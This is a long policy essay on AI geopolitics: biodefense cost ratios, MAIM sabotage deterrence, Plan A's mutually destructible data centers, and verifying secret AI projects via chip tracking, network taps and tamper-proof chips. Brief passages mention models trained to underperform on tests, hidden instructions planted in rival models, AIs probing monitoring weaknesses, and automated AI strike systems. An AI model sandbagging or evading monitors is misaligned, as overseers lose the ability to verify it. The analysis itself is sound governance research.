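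Defense may still be feasible at a bad cost ratio, because defenders have much more money than attackers. The $80 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of world output. Some of the defenses would also be worth buying even if nobody ever attacked, since clean indoor air prevents ordinary colds and flu. People would therefore have a selfish reason to keep their filters running through years without an attack. Mask stockpiles have no such everyday use, and governments tend to let them run down.

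Access controls can reduce the number of attempted attacks while defenses are being built. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not everyone needs a DNA synthesis machine. Such controls can fail if the equipment becomes cheap and common, so they work better alongside other layers of defense than alone.

### The time before a capability spreads

A dangerous AI capability usually appears first in one or two companies' best models. Later it reaches *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and change them. A company that offers its model online can refuse requests or block users, but someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

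The time between these two stages is the defenders' best chance to prepare. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were some months behind the strongest public ones, though the gap for any particular skill may be shorter or longer. Epoch AI noted that AISLE, a security startup, claimed some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Recognizing a flaw in the right piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program, but the claim still suggests that the lead in finding flaws may have been small from the start.

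Holding back a model can lengthen this period only at the beginning. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the general release of a model in its class. Since Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend, typical progress would have brought other leading developers to its level by about November 2026. Training also gets cheaper. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by two-thirds each year, as estimated earlier, a model that first cost $1 billion to train would cost about $12 million four years later, even without cheaper chips.

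For a given threat, defenders are ready in time if they can find the problem, make a fix and install it before the capability spreads. At Anthropic's reported pace, reviewing alone would take much longer than that if the capability spreads within months. AI might do most of the reviewing and write the fixes too, which could quickly shorten the process. But replacing medical devices, factory controllers or the ventilation in old schools will take years, however good the software is. Defenders also have to begin again with every new generation of models.

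Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, criticizes people in *The End-State Fallacy* for skipping over the next few years. He does not expect those years to resemble the long run, because AI is currently increasing the power of attackers faster than that of defenders. A world with almost no software flaws might be very stable, but it would be a mistake to plan as though that world already existed or were guaranteed.

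### How much of the program survives

The three-country example in the last section, in which a border wall made a biological attack safer for the attacker, comes from *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*. The essay criticizes "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety from new technologies comes mainly from speeding up defensive ones. Leaders before 1914 put too much faith in attack, and the essay argues that an opposite "cult of the defensive" now leads people to neglect alliances, the investigation of threats and the institutions that can stop an attacker early.

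The criticism is strongest for conflicts between great powers. If a government had secretly vaccinated its own people, better vaccines could in theory encourage it to attack, as missile defenses for cities can. Tools for finding software flaws help whoever uses them, so a government could keep the flaws it finds for spying instead of reporting them. Even the records of a defensive project are dangerous, because anyone who stole the details of thousands of unfixed flaws would have a list of targets.

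The criticism is much weaker for lone terrorists and criminals, as the essay accepts. Society can't strike first against someone it hasn't identified, so better defenses are unlikely to frighten that person into attacking. Sharing vaccines, air cleaning and software fixes with everyone, including rivals, also avoids the problem of one country being able to attack because it alone is protected. This leaves a narrower program of "careful defensive steering", which involves considering who each defense protects and what it might encourage them to do.

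That program could support the end state in which nearly everyone has access to strong AI, but in nearly every field somebody would have to maintain the defenses by continuing to find flaws, replace old cryptography and watch for new diseases. The arrangement would come close to being self-enforcing only where people had everyday reasons to keep the defenses up, and where attacks still failed after the strongest models had become freely available without safeguards. It depends on forbearance if safety requires a few companies to withhold a model or everyone to refrain from an attack that would work.

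A year with few attacks is weak evidence of strong defenses while most potential attackers still lack the best tools. Counting the flaws that defenders have found can also mislead, because a flaw they haven't fixed is still open to anyone else who finds it. Better evidence would come from giving skilled testers the strongest available models, without safeguards, and asking them to attack an ordinary hospital that had installed updates on its usual schedule.

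## Whether threats to sabotage AI projects can keep rivals in check

A state that could not survive a rival's superintelligence might still be able to stop the rival from finishing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a theory of deterrence on that possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The theory describes the standoff mentioned earlier, based on threats of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

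### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reserve sabotage for projects that could give one state power over all the others. Data centers that run ordinary chatbots would not be targets. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, since that could start an intelligence explosion. Rivals would have reason to fear this because the leader could dominate them if it kept control of the result, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control.

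A rival would start with espionage, to learn what to target. It could then secretly tamper with a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly hack a data center's cooling or power supply, and after that it could bomb the building. Attacks on targets unrelated to AI are at the top of this *escalation ladder*. Starting at the bottom gives the other side a chance to back down.

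This situation can arise without a formal agreement. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, and no government would stake its survival on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. AI projects are also hard to protect. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the biggest data centers give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that most laboratories have lax security.

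Even MAIM's supporters expect that it would have to be maintained, because they think the threats would arise on their own but keeping the standoff calm would take more work. Their proposals include telling rivals which projects would provoke sabotage, building data centers far from cities, leaving them without heavy defenses and letting rivals inspect them.

### Stopping a project and punishing a state

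*Deterrence by punishment* means threatening to harm whoever takes an action, even if the action succeeds, as with economic sanctions. *Deterrence by denial* means making the action likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally that a neighbor might invade. Nuclear retaliation is a form of punishment, while MAIM is mostly denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

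A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is in one respect more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A state that has already lost its cities gains little by destroying the enemy's, so the enemy may doubt that it would, whereas a state that can still stop a rival's superintelligence has an obvious reason to do so. But it has to attack a country that has not attacked it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, but mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) makes striking first the normal way to keep order.

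Denial also has to work nearly every time. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that a state loses its AI program whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals wreck the project. It may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth V to the racing state, the project costs K, and sabotage works with probability s. If successful sabotage also brings a further penalty P, racing doesn't pay when

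s ≥ (V − K)/(V + P).

If a rival stands to gain a prize of 100 from a project that costs 5, and faces no further penalty, sabotage has to work at least 95% of the time to deter it. Adding a penalty of 100 when sabotage succeeds lowers the requirement to 47.5%.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push it toward safer ones. The state would also have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. If it fortified its data centers and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

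The penalty P would come from those next steps. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis had already argued that sabotage alone would probably only delay a determined racer. To deter one, rivals would have to threaten other targets or general war. That makes the threat stronger but gives up the main advantage of denial, which is usually less likely to escalate.

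### Knowing when to strike

A saboteur has to know what its rival is doing, and Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would know enough in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centers are the easiest to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A breakthrough could also come too fast for spies to report, or in one of a dozen laboratories they were not watching closely. The spying itself may cause trouble, because a rival can't easily tell whether an agent is monitoring its progress or stealing its secrets.

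Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is making a secret bid for dominance. Spies detect 90% of real bids, but they also raise the alarm in 5% of the years without one. An alarm is then correct only about 27% of the time (0.018/0.067). A state that goes to war when it sees more than a 20% risk of domination, as in the earlier example of preventive war, would attack after every alarm and be wrong nearly three times in four. Its rival could do the same calculation and decide to attack before the next alarm.

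Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They are right about where the fear comes from. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would reduce false alarms. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it needs inspections to see it. To avoid this problem, a state would have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which he says seems unprecedented.

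The saboteur also has to decide how much progress is too much. Abecassis argues that fully automated research is about the latest place to draw a red line, and leaves almost no time to respond. AI takes over research gradually, so if it did half of a laboratory's research one year, 60% the next and 70% the year after, no single step would look like a reason to start a war. An earlier line would also cover useful products, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research.

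Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. If warnings fail, a minor act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

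Vague threats deter in many cases, but they may work less well against a bid for superintelligence. A country that brought down the American power grid would still face the American armed forces the next day. If a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage by going slightly past a vague line, it would no longer need to worry about the response. Vagueness is therefore safest early on, when a state that crosses the line by mistake would still have to fear the response. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor more easily, though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

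### Whether sabotage would stop anything

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM has none of them to the same degree. A nuclear missile almost certainly destroys its target, but a company can rebuild a data center, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Developers also save copies of a model as they train it, so after a cyberattack they can go back to the last good one. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of the ones it could have hit. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides down, but none stopped AI development.

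Supporters can reply that building defenses such as bunkers takes time and money, which slows a rival's AI project. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a saboteur could plant hidden instructions in a rival's models, or merely claim to have done so. The rival might then be afraid to use those models in its armed forces.

Delay can also change who has to be deterred. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back nine, the saboteur ends up three months ahead, and the former leader has a strong reason to strike back. Sabotage reduces the pressure to race only if the saboteur slows down too. Delaney thinks a state worried enough to attack would probably agree to do so.

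Wildeford and Delaney also worry that nobody would know who was responsible for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, since a racer who expects the project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever might sabotage it. That is a good answer for deterrence by denial, but it doesn't help an angry government with nuclear weapons decide whom to blame after an attack.

### How long MAIM is meant to last

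Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a transitional measure. They hope it will hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to a deterrence regime whose stability they can verify. That is less than nuclear deterrence has already achieved. MAIM also relies on conditions that may not last. AI projects are easy to sabotage because they need enormous data centers and have weak security, and every act of sabotage would give their owners a reason to make them less vulnerable.

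It is uncertain whether threats of sabotage would work even during the transition. Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Together these give about a 25% chance that all three claims are true. This estimate doesn't cover whether such a standoff could last for decades, which he thinks depends on verification.

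Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would protect, hide and disperse its own. Frelinger and Mueller also favor resilience. The disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps that help some fields much sooner than others, so that no single moment would bring total dominance. In that case, protecting data centers would reassure everyone. But if one project could leap ahead in a few months, its rivals would see the same protection as preparation for the leap.

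### Data centers that a rival can destroy

An agreement could deliberately make AI projects vulnerable. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development, includes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it "a version of MAIM". Each country would be able to destroy the data centers the other had built since the agreement began. If the agreement collapsed, both would lose the computing power they had added, and the race would restart from roughly where it had stopped.

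In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo described two ways to let the United States and China disable each other's chips. American chips would stop working unless they regularly received coded messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. In case somebody found a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other country's troops could reach them quickly. Kokotajlo expects that staff about to lose a data center would wreck the chips themselves. He thinks sending troops to these sites would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at Northern Virginia.

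MACD fixes several of MAIM's problems. Both sides know where the targets are, they have agreed in advance that a breach justifies an attack, and few people live nearby. But the host countries could also seize or destroy the machines. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Kokotajlo agrees that hosting would give a country real power over the chips, and thinks this is why some countries would volunteer.

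### Detecting, destroying and choosing to destroy

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, raises three challenges for MACD. The first is speed of detection. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the agreement might take two weeks, or even a day, after years of chip building. If inspectors need three days to confirm a breach, leaders need two to decide and soldiers need one to act, the response takes six days, which is soon enough to stop a year-long explosion but far too late to stop a one-day one. A violator could also copy its best models to a safe place while the inspectors were checking.

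Kokotajlo proposes publishing records of research at the data centers in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments can watch. Monthly audits would leave a month to cheat between checks. Davidson doubts that any monitoring system could be reliable enough if a violator set millions of expert-level AIs to look for its weaknesses. He suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, though he admits this is tricky because the people who improve the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses.

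The second challenge is to destroy the machines before the violator can protect them. The violator might fly in troops, or might already have secretly disabled the shutdown codes. Davidson proposes barring each country from keeping any military forces near its own data centers.

He worries most about whether the betrayed country would choose to act. Nuclear deterrence works because an attacker expects retaliation. Under MACD, however, the country responding to a breach is the first to destroy data centers, so it has to expect retaliation, and the fear of losing its own data centers holds it back.

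Suppose the United States breaks the agreement and China finds out in time. If China destroyed American data centers, it would lose its own. It would also fall further behind, because each country would still have the chips it owned before the agreement, stored out of its rival's reach. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Of the stored chips, the United States has 80% and China has 8%. Destroying the data centers would therefore increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. China's choice might look like this, using invented payoffs:

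| China's payoff | Destroy | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | −50 | 0 |
| Chance of winning a prize worth 100 | 10%, worth 10 | 35%, worth 35 |
| Risk of an AI catastrophe that costs 500 | 20%, or −100 | 30%, or −150 |
| **Total** | **−140** | **−115** |

Both options are terrible, but racing is better. If China put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40% instead of 30%, racing would score −165 and China would destroy the data centers. The break-even point is 35%. If the economy came to depend on AI so heavily that the loss from destroying them rose from 50 to 100, the break-even point would be 45%. So the threat becomes less believable as the data centers become more valuable, and it depends on an estimate of danger that a new government might revise.

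The economic cost could be even higher. Davidson points out that a country with its chip factories intact could soon replace the data centers, and one with billions of robots could soon replace the factories. To prevent a rapid recovery, the enforcer would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and would lose its own in return. By then, factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

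Kokotajlo accepts that carrying out the threat would do huge damage, and he thinks it should, because countries would otherwise threaten it in every trade dispute. He expects a government to accept the damage when it is frightened enough, and to use ordinary diplomacy when it isn't. He says this could fail if a future American president believed that superintelligence had become safe and other governments were unsure. Those governments might all be unwilling to wreck the world economy over a disaster that probably wouldn't happen, and the United States would call their bluff. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than today's race, because everyone would have had several more years to study the risks. That is a reasonable argument that the plan would be an improvement, but the agreement would still go unenforced when one side is confident that superintelligence is safe and the other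 is in doubt.

A potential violator would weigh all three challenges together. If its rival has a 90% chance of detecting the breach in time, a 90% chance of then being able to destroy the violator's data centers and a 60% chance of choosing to do so, the violator has about a 49% chance of losing them. If the rival's chance of choosing to strike were 90% instead, the violator's chance of losing the data centers would rise to about 73%.

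### Automating the decision

Davidson suggests a possible fix that doesn't rely on human resolve. As the stock of compute grows, states could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. A violator could then no longer hope that its rival would hesitate or that business leaders would talk the rival's government out of striking.

If a machine attacks automatically, no one can stop it when something is wrong with the evidence. Suppose each side has such a system, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of them attacks by mistake is about 7%. If the daily chance is 1 in 10,000, it is about 52%. Engineers could make the systems less sensitive, but then they would miss more real violations. A third country might also fake a violation to make the two leading powers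 destroy each other's compute. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can step in, and they favor requiring human approval.

The machine would also need an exact definition of a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that Plan A explains in detail how each side could watch and destroy the other's compute, but contains no actual decision procedures. People can negotiate over an ambiguous research project, but an automated system needs a rule set beforehand for whether to bomb it, and a clever violator would stay just inside that rule.

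It might be safer to automate only the coded messages. A false alarm would then switch off the chips for a few days while people investigated, and they could switch the chips back on if they found nothing. This would delay a violator that had not tampered with its chips, but if it had, someone would still have to decide whether to send the troops.

### Three or more powers

Having more rivals makes sabotage more likely to stop a racer, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely. If two states each have an independent 60% chance of stopping a racer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. But if five states each have an independent 5% chance per year of attacking because of a false alarm, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in a given year is about 23%. Each state might also leave the sabotage to the others, since whoever acts risks retaliation while all of them benefit.

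States that have fallen behind would be especially hard to satisfy. Russia has a weak AI industry, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader. A joint slowdown would not give Russia a share of the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja say such a country might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their models.

MACD becomes harder to arrange as the number of powers grows, because each wants to be able to stop every other. Two powers need two such relationships, three need six and five need twenty. Davidson imagines that Europe has caught up and has put some of its data centers within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. The United States could no longer stop Europe alone. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centers within China's reach, and China and Europe might instead race together.

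The alternative is to put every data center within reach of every power. Any power could then destroy the others' compute or threaten to, and a country with few data centers of its own would have little to lose by doing so. Kokotajlo would not want North Korea to have that ability, and he expects difficult negotiations over who should have it.

### What would make the threat reliable

Threats to sabotage AI projects can at most make an arrangement maintained, because somebody has to keep the targets exposed and the means of attack ready. For the threats to work, racing must leave a state worse off even if the response is up to the most reluctant government likely to hold office in a rival country. Rivals could test the machinery by withholding the coded messages for a day and checking that the chips stopped. It is harder to test whether leaders would decide to respond, though they could rehearse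 the decision under realistic pressure and with the economic losses spelled out. If a racer could finish before anyone responded, or if its rivals would rather race than destroy their own economies, the arrangement depends on forbearance.

A government's ability to destroy a data center does not prove that it would do so, though people often assume it does. A lack of visible sabotage is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that the threat is working, that no government yet believes a rival is close to superintelligence, or that the saboteurs have kept their work secret.

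## Whether secret AI development could be detected

A state can't sabotage a rival's secret project or punish a breach of an agreement unless it finds out in time. To rule out a secret project, it needs to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, what they are running, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research elsewhere.

Most proposals for detecting secret AI development start with the chips because very few factories can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Ordinary devices are a poor substitute because no government could secretly link enough of them together. Training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to a Plan A estimate reported in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance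 State* by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of Plan A.

### Finding the chips

Production and sales records show how many chips left a factory and who bought them. Plan A would begin with public declarations by companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that the plan would account for every company holding more than 0.001% of the world's compute within a year. About 1% of sales would remain untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners had scrapped the chips.

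Resellers are the weak point in tracking AI chips. American rules already require exporters to trace chips to their end users, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement. One Chinese university it lists has supplied a ship-design institute ultimately owned by a state defense manufacturer, so even a correct delivery address may not show who benefits from the chips. The records exist, but the United States and China have no arrangement to audit each other's.

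Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data center and compare their serial numbers with sales records, but they can't visit a building they don't know about. Similar methods are already used in other industries, and the main obstacle is getting permission to inspect. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, so inspectors would probably have to settle for data centers.

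Undeclared data centers still use electricity and give off heat. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 1.4 million of them would need about a gigawatt before cooling, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Outsiders can already find sites that big. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* (2026) describes how Epoch AI maps them from satellite images, building permits and other local documents. A secretive government wouldn't publish the permits, though, and it could divide the same chips among 100 buildings that each use 10 megawatts, about as much as a factory. Plan A assumes that satellite images would locate only half of the chips missing from sales records, and it would offer cash and legal amnesty for the rest.

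### Checking what they are running

A data center used to answer customers' questions can look the same from the air as one used to train a forbidden model. To tell them apart, inspectors could attach *network taps*, devices that record the data passing through a cable.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world. Each tap would compute a *hash* of the data passing through it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspectors could pick a hash and demand the matching data. The operator couldn't substitute more innocent data, because its hash wouldn't match. A sealed facility would then check the data for violations without showing it to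 the inspectors.

Taps miss results that never leave the building or that someone carries out on a disk. They can also miss messages hidden in the timing of ordinary traffic, so the design includes a gateway to remove such signals. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the initial cost of outward-facing taps at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center. Taps on the much busier cables inside the data center would be harder to install.

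A simpler measure is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together have to share updates far larger than an answer to a customer. At 10 megabytes per second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from ordinary use. However, developers are working on training methods that need less communication, so a limit that works today might not work for long.

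Inspectors could also re-run a random sample of the declared work and check that the outputs match. If they re-run one job in a thousand, an operator who falsifies 100 jobs has about a 90% chance of escaping detection (0.999^100), but one who falsifies 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large training run than a small theft of computing time.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies partly on re-running work in isolated facilities, which avoids the need for chips that both sides trust. The re-run has to produce exactly the same output as the original. But a commenter on the proposal points out that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software can make the outputs differ, and that any update can introduce one. Engineers have made a single model's answers reproducible, but making every training run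 in a fleet of data centers permanently reproducible would mean rebuilding much of the software.

In 2026 these technologies are prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test site where a government-funded team attacks monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and publishes both the failures and the successes. Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. Under the plan, monitoring would add an estimated 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data center.

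*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is less confident, arguing that current prototypes are loose enough for developers to work around. Stricter measures, such as erasing the chips' memory every few minutes and accounting for more than 95% of all computation, would probably gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. That would help, but Plan A needs its monitoring to work for ten years.

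### Whistleblowers and spies

Some of the people working on a secret project will know that it breaks the agreement. If 500 people know and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 92%. With only 50 people, it is 22%. Real employees' decisions are not independent, since a government can choose loyal employees and watch them all. The United Nations brief recommends legal protections that would let employees confirm or deny what their employers say about their AI work. Such protections help least in the countries where a secret project is easiest to hide, because speaking out is already more dangerous there.

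Intelligence agencies can look for other signs, including false customers, unexplained power lines and missing scientists, but they are not ready to be relied on. After DeepSeek's sudden rise, CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* concluded that the United States and its allies lacked a reliable system for tracking China's AI progress. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood analysts with noise and disinformation, so that human sources become more important. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends, among other steps, using the American AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, work that governments have apparently barely begun.

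### What the missing 1.5% could do

The most quoted figure for Plan A, that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, comes from Alexander's introduction. Hamamoto notes that the claim in the plan itself is slightly different, that each side becomes confident the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

The estimate behind both comes from the plan's supplement on covert projects. The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it well, and that the United States carries out the tracking competently. As quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute (an 80% interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.5%. The figure of 98.5% is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the range, though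 the interval leaves about a one in ten chance that China could hide more than 1.4%.

Plan A's reporting threshold is 0.001% of the world total, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which puts that total at about 280 million. The missing 1.5% would be 4.2 million H100-equivalents, worth about $27 billion at the plan's prices. The leading companies would have far more than that, but it is still far too much to come from small-scale smuggling.

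Alexander reports that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. That depends on how fast algorithms improve. As a rough calculation, if an intelligence explosion takes one year with 100 million H100-equivalents and algorithms never improve, a project with 4.2 million would need about 24 years, and one with 1.4 million about 71. But if better algorithms kept cutting the compute required to a third each year, as in the estimates given earlier, the two projects would need only about three and four years, so hiding three times as many chips would save just one year. The larger project would need at least a decade only if algorithms improved by no more than about 17% a year.

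Plan A therefore tries to slow algorithmic research as well as count chips, but its authors disagree about how much risk remains. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project stays hidden and advances fast enough at under 10%, and concludes that a government would not find one worth trying. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, puts the overall risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at around 20%.

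A small chance of success is not enough to deter a cheater, though, because a secret project can also fail without anyone noticing. Its owner then loses little except the chips and keeps the benefits of the agreement. With the payoffs used earlier (5 for a successful breakout, 3 for compliance and 1 for a race), a cheater gains 2 by succeeding and loses 2 by getting caught, so cheating is worthwhile whenever the project is more likely to succeed than to be caught. A project with a 10% chance of success is worth trying if the chance of getting caught is only 5%.

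On this test, the arrangement is self-enforcing if even the largest project that could escape notice would leave its owner worse off. It is maintained if the project would leave its owner worse off only because inspectors, taps and spies would probably catch it first. It depends on forbearance if a government could hide enough chips to win and has a better chance of winning than of getting caught. The 98.5% is a share of chips, though people often misread it as the chance of catching a cheater. The chance of finding the remaining 1.5% could be anything from nearly zero to nearly one.

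### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips could block forbidden computations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a *guarantee processor*. All data going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could keep a record and sign statements about it with a secret key. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the key, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

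Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size unless several states approve. The guarantee processors in a data center would add up the computation used for a model and compare the total with the limit. They could report to inspectors that the model was below the limit without revealing how far below, or anything about its design. If the developer reached the limit without the signed approvals, the processors would block further training. They might also need an authorized update every three months to keep working, so that the states could change the rules and nobody could run old versions forever.

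Similar devices could show roughly where they are. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a trusted station within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of it.

Rivals could use the same hardware to reassure each other about the balance of power. A country with a leading model could install it on guaranteed chips inside a weaker rival's territory. The rival could use the model privately without the leader being able to take it away, and the leader would know that the rival could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. The rival would then have less reason for a preventive attack, because it would still have access to a leading model even if its own fell behind. This works only if the leader isn't running a better model on ordinary chips elsewhere. The hardware could also certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but nobody yet has a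 reliable way to detect a model that its developers have trained to do badly on tests.

A country would have to trust that the hardware contained no secret weakness. Some people have speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a rival would suspect similar tampering with this hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for the same device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed. The blocs could also build separate enclosures, one inside the other.

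After that, somebody has to monitor the factories. The same study proposes thorough tests on one in every thousand finished devices. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, testers would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 10,000, they would almost certainly pick one, and with a single altered device, their chance would be 0.1%. A state would need many altered chips to train a frontier model in secret, but it might need only one device that leaks its contents to steal such a model.

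A limit built into chips operates automatically, but it lasts only while people keep inspecting factories, issuing updates, repairing weaknesses and searching for chips made before the system existed. It has one advantage over a treaty enforced by threats, which is that nobody has to be willing to punish a violation the chip has already blocked. If one government can withhold the updates and shut down everyone else's chips, however, the others come to depend on its restraint. Requiring several states to agree on the rules reduces that danger but gives each of them more power to obstruct.

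Petrie and colleagues think some version is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Plan A would use cruder off switches until the technology was ready.

### Proving compliance without inviting an attack

A country could prove it has only 100 mobile missiles by showing a rival where each one is, but the rival could then destroy them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. An agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, which may be more than a state can safely allow. If inspectors must see 60% of the sites to deter cheating, but a rival that had seen 40% could attack successfully, no level of inspection would be acceptable to both sides.

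Information that helps inspectors check an AI project can also be used against its developer. A list of data centers helps saboteurs as much as inspectors. Inspecting training code can show that a project is harmless, but it also reveals discoveries that a competitor can use. Petrie and colleagues warn that ordinary inspections might speed up the AI race by transferring technology.

Hashes, sealed checking facilities and guarantee processors are technical ways to let the other side check a fact without seeing the evidence. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they raise the chance of detection at a given level of exposure. They protect secrets much better than they protect buildings, because inspectors still have to know where the chips are.

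Plan A instead accepts most of the exposure. Its default is to publish nearly all training code and algorithms while guarding the models themselves. The threat to destroy data centers (MACD) depends on each side being able to reach them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares this with two more secretive versions, using its author's rough estimates.

| Version | Share of progress that a secret project could use | Share of safety information that reaches the outside world |
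|---|---|---|
| Publish training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected auditors see them and publish redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
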